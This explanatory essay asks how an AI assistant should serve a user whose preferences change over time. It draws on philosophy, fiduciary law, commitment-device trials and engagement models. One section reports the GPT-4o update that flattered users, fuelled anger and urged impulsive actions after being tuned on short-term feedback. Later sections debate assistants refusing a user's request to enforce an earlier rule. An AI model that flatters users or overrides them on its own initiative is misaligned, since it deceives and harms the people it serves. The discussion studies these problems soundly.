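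Parfit thinks she should refuse, even though someone who has received a promise can normally release the other person from it. He argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, not the person she made the promise to. An assistant that always obeyed its current user would have cancelled the document.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a decision as one the current self makes on behalf of a group of past, present and future selves. The current self uses its own beliefs about what will happen, but scores each outcome by a weighted average of all the selves' values.

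The right choice can depend on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Her past and present selves value life in the police at 2 and life in conservation at 6. If she joins the police, the job will change her values so that her future self values that life at 18. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. If her past, present and future selves get equal weight, the police job scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3 ≈ 7.3 and conservation scores 6, so she should join the police. If her future self gets less than a quarter of the total weight, she should choose conservation.

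Pettigrew rejects equal weights because they make it too easy to give up one's values. With equal weights, someone living under an oppressive government might do better by learning to like it than by achieving modest reforms. The danger is greater when an AI can influence what people value, as Bob's conversion showed.

He therefore gives more weight to selves who are closely connected to the current one through shared memories and especially shared values. For example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. The more strongly the retired Fernando objects, the further his values are from Fernando's current ones and the less weight he has, so he can't override the commitment just by objecting strongly. A past self may also deserve weight if the current self benefits from its sacrifices.

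Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* reverses the case with the example of Fernanda, who wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that when she retires she will want to give the money to charity. Pettigrew's reasoning favours the portraits, although many people would say that her later values are better. The count's story can be reversed too. If a young reactionary made his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and later became generous, few of us would want her to hold him to it. Our sympathy for the earlier self in the original story may come more from approval of socialism or generosity than from a belief that earlier selves have rights.

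Burri also points out that Pettigrew's theory places almost no rational limits on the weights, so it can fit nearly any decision. This is a serious problem for engineers, who would have to choose the weights themselves.

Pettigrew's weights also bring back dynamic inconsistency. The weights shift as a different self becomes the current one, so Aneri may abandon a plan she has already made. Someone could exploit this with a money pump like the one described earlier. Pettigrew replies that anyone whose preferences change is open to the same trick, even a person who prefers one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon. If that doesn't make them irrational, shifting weights aren't irrational just because they can be exploited. This reply seems right, but accepting shifting weights means giving up the stationary optimum. Keeping the weights fixed for life would make the plan consistent,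 though the plan would generally depend on the date or the person's history. Pettigrew also worries that equal fixed weights would leave people following the wishes of distant selves they barely recognise.

### Asking the person to reflect

An assistant could ask which of a person's conflicting wishes they endorse after thinking about it, instead of choosing the weights itself. People have views about their own values. In Pettigrew's example, Giang cares only for serious books, films and conversation, but wishes he could enjoy frivolity a little more. An assistant that looked only at his current preferences would recommend another serious film and miss that wish.

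The answer can depend on when the assistant asks. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her current literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Other choices have the opposite problem, because they change people so that they approve of whatever they did.

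Bernheim and Rangel identify a different weakness in asking beforehand. Suppose the planner and the person at the gym door disagree, and we ask the person in advance which choice should count. They answer at the same distance from the effort as the planner, so their answer is another choice of the kind whose authority is in doubt. We could then ask which of these answers should count, but that would raise the same problem again, and so on without end.

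A person's reflective answer is more convincing when it stays the same whenever they are asked. If someone says while planning, at the gym door and a week later that they want help to exercise, none of these selves objects to the help. If they endorse the same way of scoring whole histories each time, a stationary policy can be optimal once the state includes enough of the past. If their reflective answers also change, the assistant must still decide which self's preferences should count.

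### A legal duty to someone's interests

The law has long required some people to act in another person's interests. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, owes duties of loyalty and care to the person who relies on them, known as the principal. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two reasons for these duties: the principal is vulnerable because the fiduciary has more knowledge and power, and no contract can specify everything the fiduciary should do.

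Both reasons apply to many AI systems. Users rarely read the contracts they accept, and a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to get their consent without informing them. Benthall and Shekman suggest that designers first identify whom the system serves and assess those people's best interests. Loyalty means putting those interests ahead of the operator's, and care means meeting the standards of good practice in the field. For AI assistants, they list possible duties to avoid conflicts of interest and to make the system's objective transparent. The law is still unsettled, but the European Union's Data Governance Act already requires some companies that manage people's data to act in those people's best interests.

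A duty to serve someone's interests doesn't by itself determine which self's view of those interests is correct. In some fields, the law fills this gap with an expert standard. Many American states require trustees to follow the prudent investor rule, which is based on modern portfolio theory, so a trustee needn't work out each beneficiary's taste for risk. This resembles the long-run view, which also replaces a person's momentary wishes with a standard of prudence. But no comparable expert standard exists for how to weigh an evening with one's children against a day's work.

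The duty of impartiality is more useful here. When beneficiaries have conflicting interests, a trustee doesn't have to treat them equally, but must not let self-interest or favouritism affect the balance. If a person's selves are the beneficiaries, the duty leaves room for reasonable disagreement between the long-run view, Pettigrew's weights and the others. It would still forbid a company that earns money from every extra minute of use from serving the self who wants one more video *because* that self is the profitable one, even if the company could cite the present-aim theory in its defence.

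## How an assistant should act for a time-inconsistent person

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Sunday, "If I ask for fast food on a weeknight, refuse." On Thursday evening, the same user asks it to order a burger. The two requests conflict, so the assistant has to decide how to respond.

Suppose the burger gives enjoyment of 6 on Thursday evening and harm of 9 afterwards, a meal at home is worth 0, and the user has β = 0.5 with no other discounting. On Sunday both effects are in the future, so the burger is worth 0.5 × (6 − 9) = −1.5 and the user wants to avoid it. On Thursday evening the enjoyment is immediate, so the burger is worth 6 − 0.5 × 9 = 1.5 and the user wants it.

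### Five ways to respond

| Response on Thursday | What the user eats | Planner it matches | Self it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest request | Burger | Naive | Thursday's |
| Enforce the earlier request | Meal at home | Resolute | Sunday's |
| Delay the order | Depends on when the user has to decide | Exponential, if the delay removes the bias | Sunday's, if it works |
| Remind the user, then obey | Usually the burger | Naive, unless the user values keeping plans | Thursday's |
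| Apply a commitment with agreed terms | Meal at home, unless the terms allow the burger | Sophisticated | Sunday's, with a way out for later selves |

If the assistant always obeys the latest request, Sunday's instruction has no effect. But if it always enforces that instruction, it may misread what the user meant. Perhaps the oven has broken, or the user has just come home from hospital at ten at night. If asked on Sunday, they might have agreed to an exception for such evenings. In that case their preferences haven't changed, and refusing the request helps neither their Sunday self nor their present one.

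A reminder helps a user who has forgotten Sunday's request, or whose dislike of breaking a plan outweighs the 1.5 they would gain. It doesn't change how attractive the burger is to anyone else.

A delay can work in two ways. If the user has to decide now about a burger that will come much later, the enjoyment is no longer immediate, so they value the burger at −1.5 and decline. If they wait before deciding, the burger is immediate again when they choose, so the wait helps only if the craving has faded. The delay may also need to be long. The thirsty people in the juice experiment became more patient when both options were ten minutes further away, but this user wants the burger even though delivery might take half an hour.

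To set up a commitment, the assistant has to ask on Sunday which meals count, how long the rule lasts, what the exceptions are and how the user can cancel. Suppose they agree that a cancellation takes effect the next morning. On Thursday, cancelling would allow a burger on Friday but not that night. Thursday's self values Friday's burger at −1.5, so the user keeps the rule. But if the user now thinks the later cost is only 4, Friday's burger is worth 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1, and they cancel. A day's notice therefore stops the user from acting on a craving, provided it doesn't last until the next day, but still allows a real change of mind.

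The user could instead agree to pay a fee for breaking the rule on the spot. With a fee of 4.5, the user orders on Thursday only if they would get more than 9 in enjoyment from the burger, the same threshold they would set on Sunday without counting the fee. They would still order a burger worth 12 because an old friend is visiting. But the assistant has to know β and the later harm to set the fee correctly, whereas a notice period only has to last longer than the craving. The user also loses the 4.5 even when ordering is the right decision.

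Once the state includes whether the rule is in force and whether the user has given notice, the assistant can follow a stationary policy.

### When the user can override the assistant

An assistant often can't enforce anything, because the user can take over. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model this situation with a version of the lunch walk described earlier. ("Centaurs" are teams of a human and an AI that act as one decision-maker.) In their version, a person who discounts hyperbolically asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop.

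At each step the car proposes a move, and the person either allows it or overrides it, which takes effort. The person assumes that the car will agree with them from the next step onwards, so they override whenever they prefer another move by enough to outweigh that effort. The car isn't told how much effort overriding takes or how steeply the person discounts, so it has to infer both from what they do.

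For simulated people with steep discounting (k of at least 2), the result depended on the cost of overriding:

| Cost of overriding | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | The person overrides every move they disagree with and eats a doughnut. |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | The person won't allow the direct route but accepts a detour, two steps longer, that avoids the doughnut shop. |
| Above 0.4 | The car takes the direct route to the vegan restaurant. |

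In the middle range, the car first tried the direct route and the person took over, so it learned to take the detour on later trips. The exact thresholds depend on the rewards in this small grid. The detour works because the car acts before the temptation is close. A food assistant could similarly suggest a recipe at five o'clock, before the user is hungry.

Çelikok and colleagues require that the AI never prohibit an option, so the person can always have the doughnut. However, the car in their model doesn't explain its detour, which a naive person sees as pointless but not worth the trouble of stopping. An assistant that can talk should give the reason, because a user who would refuse the detour if they knew the reason hasn't really agreed to be helped.

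Making overrides difficult, which the table might seem to support, would also protect an assistant that was wrong. In another of their simulations, the AI had a mistaken model of its environment and the person had the correct one. Overriding was easy, and the AI learned a better policy from the person's overrides.

### Removing options

An assistant with more control could remove tempting options. In *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024) study when removing options leads a naive, present-biased person through steps that someone else has chosen. In their example, Alice can complete a PhD by three routes. All three start with the same project, and the second and third also share the project after that. Alice gives full weight to the effort of her next project and a third of that weight to everything later.

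| Route | Cost of each project | Total | How costly it seems at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 6, 1, 6 | 13 | 8⅓ |
| C | 6, 1, 3, 7 | 17 | 9⅔ |

The PhD is worth 24 to her but seems worth only 8 in advance, so she is barely willing to start on route A. After the first project, the rest of B seems like less work than the rest of A (3 against 3⅓), so she switches. After the next project, the rest of C seems like less work than the rest of B (5⅓ against 6), so she switches again and ends up doing the most work.

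Alice's supervisor, Bob, wants her to do the last project on route B. If he leaves her only that route, the work seems to her to take 8⅓ units of effort, and she never starts. If he removes only the part of route C that comes after the shared projects, she starts because route A is still available, then switches to B and finishes it. A food assistant that blocked every treat could fail in the same way as Bob's first plan, because a user with no burger to look forward to on Saturday might give up the diet on Monday.

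Bob's solution serves his own interests. If he instead removed the step from A to B, Alice would finish route A at a cost of 12, the lowest possible for her. A delivery company could use the same method to steer someone towards either a healthy meal or its most profitable restaurant.

Finding the right options to remove is also hard in general. A project with 100 possible steps has about 75 million sets of five that Bob could delete. Belova and colleagues prove that, under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every case, even when Bob cares about only one step. But they find efficient methods for projects with few alternative routes, and for projects in which every route is short and few deletions are needed.

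Another approach is to add options, such as shortcuts that make a long route look easier but that the person never takes. This is a worse model for an assistant because it works by encouraging a false expectation. A sophisticated person would foresee that they wouldn't use the shortcuts.

### Do people want commitments?

Only a user with some foresight would ask for a commitment, and field trials show that demand varies a great deal.

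For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a Philippine bank to offer an account that locked savings until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account and differed mainly in the lock. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed present-biased reversals were more likely to open one. The estimate for men was similar but not statistically significant.

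After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group, equal to 81 per cent of the group's earlier savings. This average includes the majority who never opened an account. Clients could withdraw early with a hospital bill, a death certificate for a family member or proof that they had moved away. Nobody did in the first six months, so the exceptions didn't undermine the commitment.

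According to Innovations for Poverty Action, only about half the clients who opened an account had deposited money after twelve months. J-PAL's *Commitments to Save* (2021) reviews 21 such products and finds the same problem elsewhere. More than 20 per cent of people accepted each offer, but many made little use of their accounts.

Demand was much higher for limits on phone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and let a random group set daily limits on apps such as Facebook and YouTube. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, as in the fast-food commitment. Nobody was rewarded for setting limits, but 78 per cent of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the final weeks. The group's use of these apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20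 to keep the feature for three weeks.

The two trials differ in more than the length of the lock. The phone users had volunteered for a study, and its surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues expect that only offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. Participants were also slightly naive about their future use. Those without limits underestimated it by about 4 per cent, even after being reminded of their recent use.

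*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same trial, reports that some people could override a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. The wait is meant to help people choose better by having them decide now about using an app some minutes later. This is the same kind of delay that removes the immediate reward from the fast-food decision. The best length of delay is still unknown.

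The case for imposing limits on everyone is weak. About 42 per cent of participants did not want to change their phone use. In the researchers' model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of people, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The limits also had no statistically significant effect on overall well-being, so the trial is better evidence that people want commitments than that commitments make their lives much better.

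### Why engagement misreads what users want

An assistant could infer what the user wants from their food orders instead of asking. If the user buys burgers most evenings, the assistant may conclude that they like burgers and start suggesting them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

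Their model covers a platform that shows a user one item after another and sincerely wants to benefit them. The user has an impulsive system and a forward-looking one. After each item, the forward-looking system still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item has a probability p of drawing the impulsive system straight on to the next, and then the user can't leave. If a wanted item is worth v on average and the time it takes is worth W, a visit has these averages:

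- Number of items: 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)
- Net value to the forward-looking system: (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that the user wants, and the second covers the items they see because they can't stop. Both terms make the visit longer, but the second makes it less valuable. With v = 2 and W = 1, for example:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
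| No impulsive pull | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Stronger pull | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| No pull, longer-lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two kinds of content produce visits of the same average length, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth 10. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the impulsive pull of its content, the content that maximises engagement gives the user zero net value. If the pull gets any stronger, the user stops visiting. The platform therefore sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

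More pull can be good for the user, because gripping content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.8p in the example. The user then does best when p is 0.5, with 6 items and a net value of 6. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.9, where a visit averages 13.6 items and the net value is again zero.

Better evidence has to come from outside the visit. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it but use it in the moment. A food app could ask on Sunday which suggestions the user wants to see on Thursday. However, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking system's preferences are the user's real ones, and the workaholic from the discussion of welfare is a reason to doubt that this is always true.

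### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that scored well on immediate feedback, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

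OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test specifically for flattery, and the company chose to rely on the positive results from users. By Sunday, 27 April, it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and it began restoring the earlier version the next day.

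In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

The episode doesn't prove that the users were present-biased, because some may have believed the flattering answers, which is a mistake about facts. But a thumbs-up reflects what the user wants just after receiving the answer, and a user who wants a burger on Thursday will probably rate an assistant higher if it orders one. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, though it also rewards an assistant for changing what satisfies people.

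### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should behave, and Anthropic's is more explicit about the conflict between a user's selves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should care about people's long-term well-being and not serve their short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It also says Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance for its own sake, but that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming.

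OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. When OpenAI introduced a 2025 version, it said that models should help users make their own best decisions. This means not steering users to serve an agenda, but also trying to understand their goals and offering criticism when appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does. By that standard, an assistant that delays an order or avoids suggesting burgers should tell the user why.

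OpenAI now counts emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety risk and trains the model to discourage exclusive attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. Clinicians helped define what an unhealthy attachment looks like.

These principles rule out some bad designs, such as suggesting burgers because that keeps the user coming back, but they don't settle what the assistant should do on Thursday. Respect for the user's decisions could support either filling the order or keeping the commitment, because the user made both decisions. The test of reflection helps only if the user would give the same answer on Sunday and on Thursday.

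### Language models' own time preferences

An assistant might also favour one self because of how it makes trade-offs over time. A model that always favours patience would side with Sunday's self, even if the user never asked it to.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 language models lists of choices between money sooner and money later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They estimated each model's discount factor from where in the list it switched to waiting. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how much the estimate changed. The estimate could change by at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95.

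Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to this. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Others gave the same answer every time or answered almost at random. The two responsive models were more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a disaster. They also chose patiently when told to act as an AI, so their default advice might favor the long term.

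No model changed its choices when told it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues regard this as a failure to personalise. For a food assistant it seems more like a strength, because guessing someone's patience from their country would replace the user's preferences with a stereotype.

Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the individual results are now mainly of historical interest. Also, the experiment measured impatience, not dynamic inconsistency.

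*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also uses choices between sooner and later rewards. Each choice is a single word or symbol in the model's output, so researchers can compare choices across prompts and alter the model's internal activity to see what changes them. The paper notes that the discount functions that describe people may not describe AI systems, and that researchers need to check whether a model's preferences are stable across contexts. If they are not, two users with the same request could get different treatment because they worded it differently.

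### Is it paternalistic to refuse?

A critic could say that an adult who asks for a legal meal should get it. On Thursday, the user knows what they are ordering and will bear the consequences. As Whitman and Rizzo argued, inconsistency doesn't show which of two conflicting preferences is the true one, so the assistant has no grounds for trusting Sunday's self over Thursday's.

This is a good objection to an assistant that refuses on its own initiative, but it is weaker when the user made the rule. The Philippine bank didn't decide that its clients should save more, and an assistant that keeps an agreed commitment doesn't have to decide that burgers are bad. Always obeying the latest request isn't neutral either, because it prevents people from binding themselves, which many of the phone users were willing to give up money to do.

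The critic could reply that people sometimes agree to commitments out of confusion or to please whoever is offering them. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found this. They answer that their participants kept using the limits for twelve weeks, and that those who did so also tended to show other signs of wanting help with self-control. A food assistant has less evidence after one remark on a Sunday, so it could ask the user to confirm the rule on another day before first enforcing it.

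The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the user has other ways to get the burger. The refusal is a small obstacle if they can phone the restaurant, but close to a ban if the assistant also controls their phone, payments and front door. So the more an assistant controls, the easier it should be for the user to cancel a commitment.

An assistant should refuse to enforce some rules even if the user set them. Someone with an eating disorder might ask it to refuse nearly all food, and enforcing that rule could be dangerous. If an assistant thinks it has detected present bias in a user's food orders, it has reason to offer a commitment but not to impose one, because the same orders can come from a user who regrets every burger or from one who simply likes them.

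If the user agreed to terms on Sunday, the assistant should normally keep to them on Thursday, including the exceptions and the notice period. If the user only made a one-sentence request on Sunday, the assistant can't tell whether they wanted a firm refusal or just a reminder. It should mention the request, ask whether something has changed, and order the burger if the user still wants it. It can then offer to agree on proper terms after dinner, when the user is no longer hungry.
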